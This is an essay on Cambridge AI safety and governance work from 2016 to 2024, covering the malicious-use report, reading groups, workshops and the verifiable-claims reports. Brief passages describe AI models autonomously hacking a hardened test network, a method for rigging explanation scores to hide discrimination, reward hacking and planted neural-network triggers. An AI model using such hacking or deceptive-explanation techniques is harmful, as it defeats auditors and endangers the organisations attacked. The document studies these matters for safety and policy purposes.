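One part covers lessons from cybersecurity, where companies hire "red teams" to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first, and researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the vendor privately before they publish. The authors asked whether AI developers should do the same. They also asked whether chips could have security features, such as one that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off a chip without deleting the original. Many people at the workshop were sceptical that formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs, would work for complex AI,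 but the authors thought it more promising for hardware and for parts of a system.

Another part is about openness, including whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share them only with trusted organisations. An alternative is "central access", where a company keeps a model on its own computers and lets customers use it under conditions. Of the remaining two parts, one covers the culture of the field, including ethics teaching and protection for whistleblowers. The other covers technology and policy, including legal liability, public monitoring of computing hardware, and tools that protect privacy. Some of the same authors developed several of these ideas in a 2020 report.

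### The reception and the dispute over publication

The report got far more attention than academic work usually does. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at the Future of Humanity Institute, says on its website that hundreds of news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It also lists praise from Rory Stewart, then a British minister, and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

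Some of the coverage was more dramatic than the report. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* presented it as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, but the report looked five years ahead and nearly all its claims were conditional. Simonite's (2018) Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, focused on the moral burden that the report placed on researchers.

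The report's influence on policy is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from the authors. In 2019 Belfield wrote in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that a House of Lords committee had featured the report and that the authors had since consulted several governments and companies. He and Avin also sent the report's recommendations to the European Union's expert group on AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told its management board that this had helped influence the group's ethics guidelines, but gave no example of a passage that changed.

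The proposals on openness drew the most opposition. MIT Technology Review covered them under a headline about keeping some advances secret. Readers discussing the article on the technology news site Slashdot, under the title *AI Experts Say Some Advances Should Be Kept Secret*, objected that criminals and oppressive governments would get the information anyway. They argued that secrecy would only deprive everyone else of the means to defend themselves and give states an advantage that nobody should grant them. The comments were anonymous, but serious researchers have similar worries.

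The report had already answered some of these objections. It conceded that restricting code would never fully work, because determined and well-funded attackers could steal it, but argued that a combination of measures, including more careful disclosure, could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Reproducing a result takes more skill when the researcher describes it without releasing the code or the trained model. The report also said that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and that anyone who restricts publication should give the reasons in public. The headline went too far, since the report described the benefits of openness as clear and said it aimed to start a discussion.

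Much of the disagreement is about which attackers matter. Withholding a model may greatly hinder a small-time fraudster but does little against a foreign intelligence service. Allan Dafoe, one of the report's authors, and Toby Shevlane argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publication can help attackers or defenders more, depending on factors such as whether adequate protection is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing themselves. On this view, publishing a software flaw that has a patch makes more sense than publishing a better tool for impersonating people.

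Other researchers wanted to keep publishing but change what went into a paper. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that researchers who publish potentially harmful work should also discuss technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. At CFI, Jess Whittlestone worked on the dispute with Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), they traced it to different beliefs about how much harm misuse and secrecy cause, how well restrictions work, and what more advanced systems will require.

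OpenAI, where three of the authors worked, endorsed risk assessment before publication and selective sharing as possible solutions. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a system that generates text, out of concern about synthetic media. Belfield listed this among the promising developments since the report. But OpenAI had been working on its own policies for two years when the report came out, and its staff helped write the report, so the influence could easily have run from OpenAI to the report.

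### The forecasts in late 2026

The report's forecasts are difficult to score because it gave no probabilities for its scenarios, warned that some might not be technically possible within five years, and made its main predictions conditional on weak defences. Their general direction can still be compared with what has happened since.

Their prediction about automated hacking looks very good, although the strongest evidence came late. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

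The price matters as much as the success. An attack that once needed a skilled team now costs less than a cheap laptop, so an attacker could afford to try it on many more organisations. This is the same argument as for phishing, applied to a much harder task. However, the test conditions favoured the models, which ran with their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra starting access because of a setup error. The test therefore shows what the models can do but gives little evidence of how often criminals succeed against real companies.

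It also came almost four years after the report's five-year window ended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on the same network, and before April 2026 no model had succeeded even on the institute's small, weakly defended one. But Brundage and colleagues had written that AI hacking tools might eventually perform much better than humans, "though perhaps not for some time".

The prediction that defenders would benefit from the same tools has also held up. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models and reported them to the makers. News of the flaws leaked early, and within days SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy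 servers, but no mass exploitation.

The five-year window was just about long enough for the forecasts about tailored text. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months before the window closed, and gave the public a cheap way to write fluent messages in many languages. The forecasts about drones had weaker early support. In 2019 Belfield pointed to two examples, neither of which was evidence of an attack that depended on AI. The Venezuelan government had claimed that someone tried to assassinate its president with a drone, which Belfield thought was probably propaganda, and British police had spent days failing to deal with a drone over Gatwick airport.

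Some of the report's ideas about openness have become ordinary practice. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This is risk assessment before publication, but the two companies decided on it themselves, whereas the report had imagined independent institutions holding back a result until defences were ready.

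Central access is also now normal for the strongest models. An open question in the report was whether the gap in technology would be wide enough to stop people without access from building the same thing. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind the leaders, so restricting access gives defenders only a little extra time.

### The authors and Cambridge's engineers

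The authors appear in order of contribution. Brundage is first and Avin second, and both are corresponding authors. The other three from Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield, are sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth. All four Cambridge authors gave CSER as their affiliation, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave CFI as well.

Seven authors came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so it and CSER supplied eleven of the 26. Brundage and Avin ran a workshop together, led the drafting for a year and took joint responsibility for the report. Their institutes were connected before the project began, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had come to CSER from the Future of Humanity Institute.

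No author gave a Cambridge technical department as an affiliation, so the report is not a joint paper. The technical expertise came from places such as OpenAI, Stanford and Endgame, an American security company. Two Endgame researchers, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, had done some of the experiments that the digital security chapter relies on. Neither they nor Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford attended the workshop. Only 16 of the 26 authors were at the Oxford meeting, although Vice reported that 26 leading AI researchers had met there, and several of the 16 were lawyers or specialists in international security. The chairs seem to have looked for more technical help after the meeting, and they found it outside Cambridge.

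Ross Anderson is the one known exception. He attended the workshop, and the acknowledgements thank him among people who commented on drafts or had helpful conversations with the authors. The reference list also includes a chapter on internet security that he co-wrote. He may have contributed a lot, since a security engineer of his experience could greatly improve a draft in an afternoon. The custom of thanking helpers instead of listing them as authors doesn't explain his absence from this author list, which has 26 names, including other engineers. He may have been too busy or disagreed with the conclusions, or perhaps nobody asked him.

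The report also cites a paper from the Computer Laboratory. The authors suggest that a small computing charge on each use of an AI service could make mass phishing uneconomic. They refer readers to *Proof-of-work proves not to work*, a critique of the same idea for email, and link to a copy on the laboratory's website. This is weak evidence of collaboration, since citing a colleague's paper takes much less effort than working together, and they would presumably have found this one just as easily from Oxford.

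The absence of anyone from CBL is more understandable, since it was not a security lab and most of the report was about security. But Weller, an engineer with a post at CFI, planned to borrow methods from formal verification for his project there. Formal verification was one of the subjects that divided opinion at the workshop, which CFI co-organised, yet he is not listed among the participants or in the acknowledgements. He may have helped informally, since the authors admitted that they would surely forget to thank some people.

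On 1 March 2018, nine days after the first news stories about the report, Avin gave a guest lecture in a Computer Laboratory course. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018), divide the subject into four boxes, for accidents and malicious use in the near and long term. The new report fills the box for near-term malicious use, and the box for long-term malicious use contains only a sad face.

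## 2016 to 2020: a shared seminar, workshops and papers by engineers and philosophers

In October 2017, while CSER and its Oxford partners were drafting their report on malicious use, a Cambridge student group called Engineering Safe AI began meeting in CBL's seminar room to read papers on AI safety. The group brought alignment research into the Department of Engineering more than three years before David Krueger started a group there.

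### Engineering Safe AI

Each week someone briefly presented a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind or a university, and the group discussed it. The group's question, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, was how to design AI systems that do what their users truly intend, even as the systems become more capable. Newcomers needed only a basic understanding of machine learning. The organisers hoped the meetings would lead to new research collaborations.

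Adrià Garriga Alonso, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, organised the group and did much of the presenting, including five of the last twelve talks. The University of Cambridge's archive page, *Engineering Safe AI*, lists 38 talks, the last in June 2019. Cambridge terms last about eight weeks, so the group met in roughly four out of five term-time weeks.

Most topics were technical, and some were quite abstract. Embedded agency, for example, is the problem that an AI system is part of the world it reasons about, whereas much of the standard theory treats an agent as separate from that world. A real system is smaller than its surroundings, so it can't hold a complete model of them, and it may be able to change its own workings.

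The session on side effects was closer to ordinary engineering. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, the robot loses no reward by breaking a vase in its path. The group read about relative reachability, a method that penalises a system for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A broken vase cannot be restored, so the method penalises the robot for breaking it even if the designer did not consider vases.

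In February 2019 the group read a series of online posts by Rohin Shah and others about ambitious value learning, the attempt to learn or write down all human values and then give them to an AI system to maximise. In his notice for the session, *Ambitious Value Learning* (University of Cambridge, 2019), Garriga Alonso called this the traditional agenda of AI safety and almost the only solution for anyone who expects AI systems to pursue long-term goals, but Shah's posts challenged that view.

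One of the last twelve talks, "Who do we want to control human-level AI?", was about governance. Jade Leung, of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave it on a Friday evening at St John's College. The group had also discussed a paper that compared alignment to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Nobody known to have worked at CSER or CFI gave any of the twelve talks, although several people at CSER could have spoken about governance.

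In reports to its management board in autumn 2018 and spring 2019, CSER wrote that it had continued to support the group and wanted master's and doctoral students to consider careers in AI safety. It did not specify whether it gave money, advice or something else, and the support may have included little beyond the pizza.

No list of attendees has been published. People from Cambridge, several of them apparently students, gave ten of the last twelve talks, and all but Leung's took place in CBL's seminar room. No joint paper is known to have come from the meetings, which is unsurprising for a student reading group. CSER's aim was to recruit people to the field, which the group could have done well even if no engineer worked with a philosopher.

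### Papers on trust and transparency

The best-known papers from Weller's project at CFI are about transparency. His 2019 study with Umang Bhatt and others found that companies mostly used explanations of their models for debugging. *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), which CFI lists among its resources, raised the worse problem that a company could deliberately make its explanations misleading.

Botty Dimanov, Bhatt, Mateja Jamnik and Weller studied methods that score how important each input is to a model. If a bank's lending model relies partly on applicants' sex, for example, an auditor would expect sex to have a high score. The four researchers showed how to modify a trained model, with little change in its accuracy, so that many popular methods make a sensitive input look unimportant even though the model can still discriminate.

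If the law required only that a bank publish importance scores, a bank could discriminate and still comply by using this attack. The attack requires someone who controls the model and wants to deceive. An auditor could also ignore the explanations and compare how often the model approves similar men and women, and the attack would do little to hide a difference in those rates.

So the engineers had a result that governance researchers could use. But there is no sign that any of the four authors worked mainly at CFI, so the paper is technical safety work that one of the centres supported and publicised, rather than a joint paper.

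### The paper on machine ethics

One paper by Weller does count as joint. He wrote *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018) with Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, and two of its postdoctoral philosophers, Rune Nyrup and Karina Vold. The paper discusses whether engineers should try to build machines that reason about right and wrong.

Anyone counting affiliations would miss this collaboration, because the first-page note lists all four authors at CFI. Weller's machine learning post elsewhere in the university appears only in his biography at the end.

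The argument depends on a distinction between ethically aligned machines and machines that can reason about ethics. A machine is aligned if its behaviour adequately preserves, and ideally furthers, the interests and values of the people it affects. It reasons about ethics if it processes information to solve an ethical problem that is hard, given what it has to work with. A cash machine can be perfectly aligned without reasoning about ethics, because its designers have already decided when it should pay out.

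Cave and colleagues gave the example of a system that watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. Estimating blood sugar this way is a hard factual problem, but the ethical rule the system follows is trivial. The ethical problem is not trivial for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, if it has to learn when protecting their health justifies overriding their wishes.

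Engineers therefore have reason to build ethical reasoning into a machine only where there is what the authors called moral complexity. This requires both that human ethicists cannot state a general rule that settles every case and that the machine may face too many morally different situations to list in advance. A complicated automated factory may not qualify, because if all that matters morally is that the machines stop when a person walks in, the designers can program that rule.

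The possible benefits fall into four groups, depending on whether the machine or its user behaves better, and whether the improvement is in single decisions or in how people hold each other to account.

| | Single decisions | Morality as a social system |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A care robot weighs a patient's health against their wishes | A hospital system gives its reasons for putting one group of patients first |
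| The person | Software points out that someone's dinner order conflicts with their views on climate change | Philosophers have to state their theories precisely enough for a computer to apply |

The paper sets several risks against these benefits. The most familiar is failure, since a machine may start from false information or bad training examples. A small mistake becomes serious if a manufacturer repeats it in every car it sells. People have learned to predict and manage each other's mistakes, but machines often fail where a person would not. Someone could also corrupt a machine that is good at moral argument and use it to talk people into doing wrong.

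Another risk comes from disagreement about values. Some philosophers, called monists, think that there is always a fact about which action is best. Mathematically, this means that the possible actions are totally ordered: for any two actions *a* and *b*, either *a* is at least as good as *b* or *b* is at least as good as *a*. Value pluralists accept only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of actions may not be ranked at all. If they are right, even a perfect reasoner can't find the best action in every dilemma, because sometimes there isn't one.

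A person in that position has to choose, and different people choose differently. A machine needs a rule for choosing, and if a company installs the same rule in millions of machines, it may impose its programmers' values on everyone. Cave and colleagues called this value imperialism and thought it could easily happen by accident.

The authors also worried that a machine able to reason morally might itself deserve moral consideration. Some philosophers grant this status on the basis of sophisticated reasoning or self-awareness. If engineers built a machine that qualified, people might have a duty not to switch it off, and that duty would be very disruptive if hospitals and schools depended on the machine.

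The last risk is that people get worse at moral judgement. Automation can hide a lack of skill, weaken skills through disuse, and then hand control back to people in the most difficult cases. The paper's example is the Air France crash in which the pilots responded badly when their plane stalled. Hospital staff who leave everyday ethical decisions to a machine may also be unprepared when it leaves a hard one to them. In the extreme case, people would no longer know what it meant for the machine to be wrong.

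Cave and colleagues concluded that there were good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but that these were insufficient unless researchers could manage the risks or regulators confined moral reasoning by machines to low-risk settings. The paper's distinctions are more useful than this cautious conclusion. Engineers can use its test for moral complexity, for instance, to decide when a fixed rule is enough.

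The authors are listed alphabetically and published no note on their contributions, so who contributed what is partly guesswork. Vold was the corresponding author, and the long discussions of agency, intention and moral status fit her background in the philosophy of mind. Nyrup worked on explanation and bias. Weller's contribution is most likely in the passages on explainable AI, which cite his 2017 paper on transparency, and in the point that inputs designed to fool a model show how differently machines fail, though a well-read philosopher could have written those passages too.

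The paper contains no experiment or algorithm, so Weller seems to have joined a mainly philosophical project. But the collaboration was certainly more than nominal, as the four revised the manuscript four times in the eight months before the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, accepted it. The paper also connects with Weller's technical work. Cave and colleagues wanted a machine's explanations to reflect its actual reasoning, at least to some degree, and the 2020 attack showed that popular explanation methods could fail to do so.

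No other small joint paper from these years is known. The closest is "Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics" (2019), which Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER wrote with José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, computer scientists from Valencia rather than Cambridge.

### Workshops with machine learning researchers

The Valencia paper appeared at SafeAI, a workshop that CSER helped organise at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The first SafeAI took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh edited the proceedings with Hernández-Orallo and researchers from the University of Liverpool, a French government laboratory and the defence company Lockheed Martin, according to CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019).

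The organisers invited papers on subjects ranging from industrial safety standards to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the series was meant to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. A team from IBM won the best paper prize for a method of detecting whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in a neural network.

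CSER told its management board that its workshops had helped encourage leading machine learning researchers to produce over 20 safety papers. This probably overstates their influence, since teams such as IBM's may well have done the work anyway. But the workshops did give researchers a respectable place to publish, which mattered because the field had few.

Cambridge's engineers were slow to take it up. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 21 papers and an invited talk under *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019). Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh are the only recognisable Cambridge authors.

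The second workshop, in New York in February 2020, did better, with two papers co-written by Weller among the 24 listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020): the one on misleading explanations and another on making fair decisions with a limited budget. Over the two years, the workshops had at most four technical authors from Cambridge: Weller, Dimanov, Jamnik and Bhatt. SafeAI's 2020 programme lists both of Weller's papers in a session on fairness and bias, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as the discussant. A governance researcher was therefore due to comment in public on the work of an engineer from his own university.

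CSER and CFI also ran a series of workshops with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Yang Liu led the series. Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed had organised a forerunner in Cambridge in 2015 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI.

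Newcomb's problem illustrates why decision theorists thought they could help. A predictor offers you two boxes, an open one containing £1,000 and a closed one. It has put £1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction is right. If you treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor did, taking only the closed box is worth £1,000,000*p* on average, while taking both is worth £1,000 + £1,000,000(1 − *p*). The first is larger when *p* is above 0.5005. But the predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, and in both cases taking both boxes leaves you £1,000 better off than taking only the closed one would have.

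For people this problem is mostly a thought experiment, because nobody can predict their choices that well. But someone with a copy of a program can run it in advance and see what it chooses, so AI systems could face real versions of the problem. At the second workshop, Johannes Treutlein spoke on how decision theory for such problems differs between humans and machines.

The first workshop, at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017, had ten speakers, according to PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017* (2017). They included Pedro Ortega of DeepMind and the computer scientist Joe Halpern of Cornell, but nobody from Cambridge. None of the seven invited speakers at the Munich workshop a year later came from Cambridge either, according to CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Zoe Cremer, a visiting student at CFI, gave one of the other talks in Munich.

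No Cambridge engineer is known to have spoken at the first two workshops, though some may have attended the one at Trinity, which was free to attend. This is partly because the workshops were about decision theory, which is closer to philosophy and economics than to the daily work of a machine learning lab. CBL's researchers did, however, use probability to model decisions. CSER planned a third workshop for August 2019, again with Munich.

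The two centres also found technical partners abroad. In October 2018 CFI and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab began Cambridge², a series on how to evaluate progress in AI, with meetings planned in both Cambridges. These meetings gave the centres contacts among machine learning researchers, few of them in the Department of Engineering.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

The SafeAI organisers wanted to discuss short-term and long-term problems together. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues told participants in their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2020), that the field "must be voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave had already made a related case in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

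*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain dangers such as AI systems that surpass people at most things. It argued that treating these concerns as disconnected was a mistake.

They told researchers with long-term concerns to pay attention to the present, because research directions, policies and partnerships chosen now could strongly affect what happens later. For example, a government that learns to inspect lending models will have inspectors and legal powers when it needs to examine something more dangerous. People working on immediate problems could, in turn, use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning.

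Many critics thought long-term concerns did harm. Baum (2016) reported that AI researchers had reacted poorly to the focus on superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems" with existing AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh answer this only in part. They give each side a reason to read the other's work, but a funder with money for one post still has to choose between an expert on privacy and a forecaster.

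Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of CFI raised a different objection in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that people use the distinction between near-term and long-term problems inconsistently and that it describes the field's real disagreements badly. The usual examples of near-term problems are imminent, well understood and due to current technology, but these traits don't always occur together. For example, a government could use today's face recognition to stay in power for fifty years. On this view, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were trying to connect two camps that they should have described differently.

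*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on AI policy, offers a reply that doesn't require the camps to settle their differences. It borrows from law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about superintelligence could both back independent audits of AI models. This seems right, but it doesn't help when the two want different things. The dispute was still going in October 2023, when Price and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, published a letter in *Nature* titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

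Work on either near-term or long-term concerns can be technical or about governance. Cambridge had examples of all four combinations, including a 2019 survey of AI ethics research that Whittlestone led.

| | Near-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Weller's work on misleading explanations | The reading group's sessions on embedded agency |
| Governance | Whittlestone's study of conflicts between ethical principles | Leung's talk on who should control human-level AI |

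Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh both worked in the two centres, so they could connect near-term and long-term concerns without involving an engineer. Weller, the engineer who worked most closely with CFI, published mainly on near-term problems such as fairness and explanation. In the Department of Engineering, long-term technical problems were regularly discussed mostly by students in the reading group, who could not hire researchers or apply for large grants with CSER.

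## 2019 to 2024: reports on checking developers' claims and governing computing power

In April 2019, fourteen months after the report on malicious uses of AI came out, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER attended a workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI development. Miles Brundage, who had led the earlier report with Avin and had since moved from Oxford to OpenAI, also attended. A year later, Brundage and Avin led another large group in writing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their own systems.

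A short article in *Science* followed in 2021 and a long report on computing power in 2024. Avin and his CSER colleague Haydn Belfield co-wrote all three works with Adrian Weller, the engineer with a post at CFI. Engineering and CSER therefore shared authorship three times in four years, though most of the other authors were at OpenAI, in Oxford or in North America.

### Verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, standards and institutions that help keep aircraft safe, rather than because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety.

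"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. "Our AI benefits society" doesn't meet this definition, because nobody has said what would count against it. A company's claim that its software for finding tumours in scans has an error rate for women within two percentage points of its rate for men does meet it, because the claim could turn out to be false. The definition doesn't require the certainty of formal verification.

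People mostly care about broad claims, such as whether a hospital's software is safe, but narrow claims are easier to check. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries handle this by writing a structured case of claims, arguments and evidence. They would split "safe to use in this hospital" into smaller claims, for example that the software is accurate on patients like the hospital's and that it raises an alert when a scan is too blurred to read. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explicit argument for why the evidence supports it, so a critic can challenge one step instead of the whole case.

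Verifiable claims might also make competition between developers less of a threat to safety. A company that can't tell whether its rival is skipping safety tests has a reason to skip them too. If each could check on the other, both could run the tests knowing that their rival was doing the same.

### An audit, an audit trail and a measurement of computing power

The proposals fall into three groups, for institutions, software and hardware. One from each shows how they were supposed to work.

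In a third-party audit, the company with the tumour software gives an independent auditor confidential access to the model and patients' scans, which the company cannot publish. The auditor runs the model on scans it chooses, compares the error rates for men and women, checks that the test patients resemble those hospitals see, and publishes its verdict without the scans. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the auditor has more to lose from a false verdict than from an unhappy client.

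Brundage and colleagues hoped that reputation, and perhaps licensing, would keep auditors honest, but they did not settle who should pay. One option was a "regulatory market", which co-authors Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had already developed as an idea. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and private bodies compete to design and run the oversight that achieves it. Developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would still have to police the auditors.

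An audit trail is a traceable log of what a system did and, ideally, of how people designed and tested it. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist at night, the car's log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, shows the sensor readings, how the software classified the cyclist and which version was running. Development records link that version to its training data and tests, and link the tests to the written safety requirements. An investigator needs these records to tell whether nobody thought of cyclists in the dark, somebody wrote the requirement but nobody tested it, or the test failed and a manager released the software anyway.

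Nuclear safety standards specify which records engineers must keep, but AI had no equivalent in 2020. The report called on standards bodies to write one and publish it free of charge, since many standards cost money to read.

The hardware example is the measurement of computing power, or "compute". To a first approximation, the number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *t* × *r* × *u*,

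where *N* is the number of chips, *t* the time in seconds, *r* the most operations a chip can do per second, and *u* the fraction of that maximum it achieves in practice. A company with 20,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 100 days at 30% of their maximum, has performed about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it tells an auditor that its only large project used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the auditor should ask about the other 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company may have spent them on serving customers, so the gap is a reason to ask a question and no more than that.

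Operations are hard to count consistently in practice. Chips can calculate with numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and an 8-bit operation takes much less hardware than a 64-bit one. A team may also start from a model that somebody else trained, and must then decide whether to count the original training. The report therefore recommended that one lab try detailed reporting on one project, and did not ask every lab to do so.

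### The ten recommendations

| Area | Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A coalition of interested groups | Set up a task force on how to run and fund third-party audits |
| Institutions | Developers | Use red teams to look for flaws, and share methods |
| Institutions | Developers | Try paying outsiders who find bias or safety flaws |
| Institutions | Developers | Share more information about incidents |
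| Software | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Developers and funders | Support research on understanding how models work, aimed at risk assessment and audits |
| Software | Developers | Build, share and use tools that protect private data during machine learning |
| Hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips |
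| Hardware | One or more AI labs | Measure the computing power behind a single project in detail |
| Hardware | Governments | Fund more computing power for academics, so that they can check industry's claims |

Most of these recommendations are modest given the "crisis of trust in AI development" that Belfield described in CSER's *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*. A task force to research options will not restore trust by itself. But several of the recommendations support each other, because an auditor can do little without records, methods for examining a model, or enough computing power to repeat a developer's experiment.

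Brundage and colleagues accepted that verifiable claims can go unverified, and that people harmed by a system may lack the power to do anything about a false claim. They thought regulation would be necessary. Competition law was another obstacle. In the United States, rival companies risk breaking it if they agree on rules among themselves, and the Supreme Court has rejected the defence that competition was unsafe. That worry was reasonable, since in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

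### The 59 authors

The five lead authors contributed equally: Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Avin and Belfield of CSER, and Jasmine Wang of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The other 54 are listed "roughly in order of contribution". According to the note on the first page, a contribution could be writing, research or reviewing a single section. Only the leads necessarily endorsed the whole report. Experts drafted the parts they knew about, and the leads revised them heavily. Only 14 of the 59 were among the 35 people at the San Francisco workshop, which neither Belfield nor Weller attended.

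Six authors gave a Cambridge affiliation. Avin (second author), Belfield (fourth) and Ó hÉigeartaigh (42nd) each listed both CSER and CFI. Tamay Besiroglu (22nd), Elizabeth Seger (40th) and Weller (46th) listed "University of Cambridge", and Weller also listed the Alan Turing Institute. Weller's main job was in Engineering. The report gives no department or centre for Besiroglu or Seger, so neither can be counted as representing the machine learning groups or the two centres.

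Their status doesn't affect whether the report counts as a joint paper. It meets the definition because it lists Weller from Engineering and Avin and Belfield from CSER. The definition is too generous here, since Weller, listed 46th of 59 authors, may only have commented on a few pages, which he could have done without speaking to anyone at CSER.

Weller would have been particularly useful on the report's passage about interpretability, which is research on how and why a model works. The passage warned that developers could use misleading explanations to win trust they didn't deserve, and Weller's 2020 paper with Botty Dimanov and others demonstrated a way to do this. But the worry was common among researchers in the area, so the overlap only suggests that he contributed to the passage. The acknowledgements also thank two other people from Cambridge: Umang Bhatt, Weller's co-author on explainability,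 and Jess Whittlestone of CFI.

CSER described the report as the work of people from many organisations, including the Turing Institute, CFI, OpenAI and Google Brain, but did not mention the Department of Engineering.

### The article in Science

In December 2021 twelve of the 59 published a shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). It kept the seven recommendations on institutions and software and dropped all three on hardware. It added Twitter's offer that July of bounties to researchers who could find bias in its image-cropping software, and the European Commission's proposal for a law that included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors.

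Weller's sixth place on this author list understates his contribution. Avin comes first as corresponding author, followed by Belfield, Brundage, Gretchen Krueger, Wang and Weller, who contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. The remaining six form another group of equal contributors. Weller had been 46th of 59 on an earlier author list. Here he was one of six main authors on a short article, and it is hard to do an equal share of that work without reading and arguing over the drafts. Among the three works, this is by far the best evidence that an engineer and CSER staff collaborated.

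Weller listed CFI, the Department of Engineering and the Turing Institute as his affiliations. The only other Cambridge engineer among the authors was David Krueger, whose alignment group was just starting and who listed both Engineering and Mila. Krueger had also been an author of the 2020 report, when he was in Montreal, so his move to Cambridge raised the number of Cambridge engineers on the project from one to two.

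The university's repository lists the article under Edgerton Avin (Avin's full surname), Belfield and colleagues. It records two grants, one from the Leverhulme Trust and one from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The entry names only the first five authors, none of them an engineer at Cambridge. The funding details could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the council had paid CSER to work on AI policy, or that the centres and the engineers had won a grant together.

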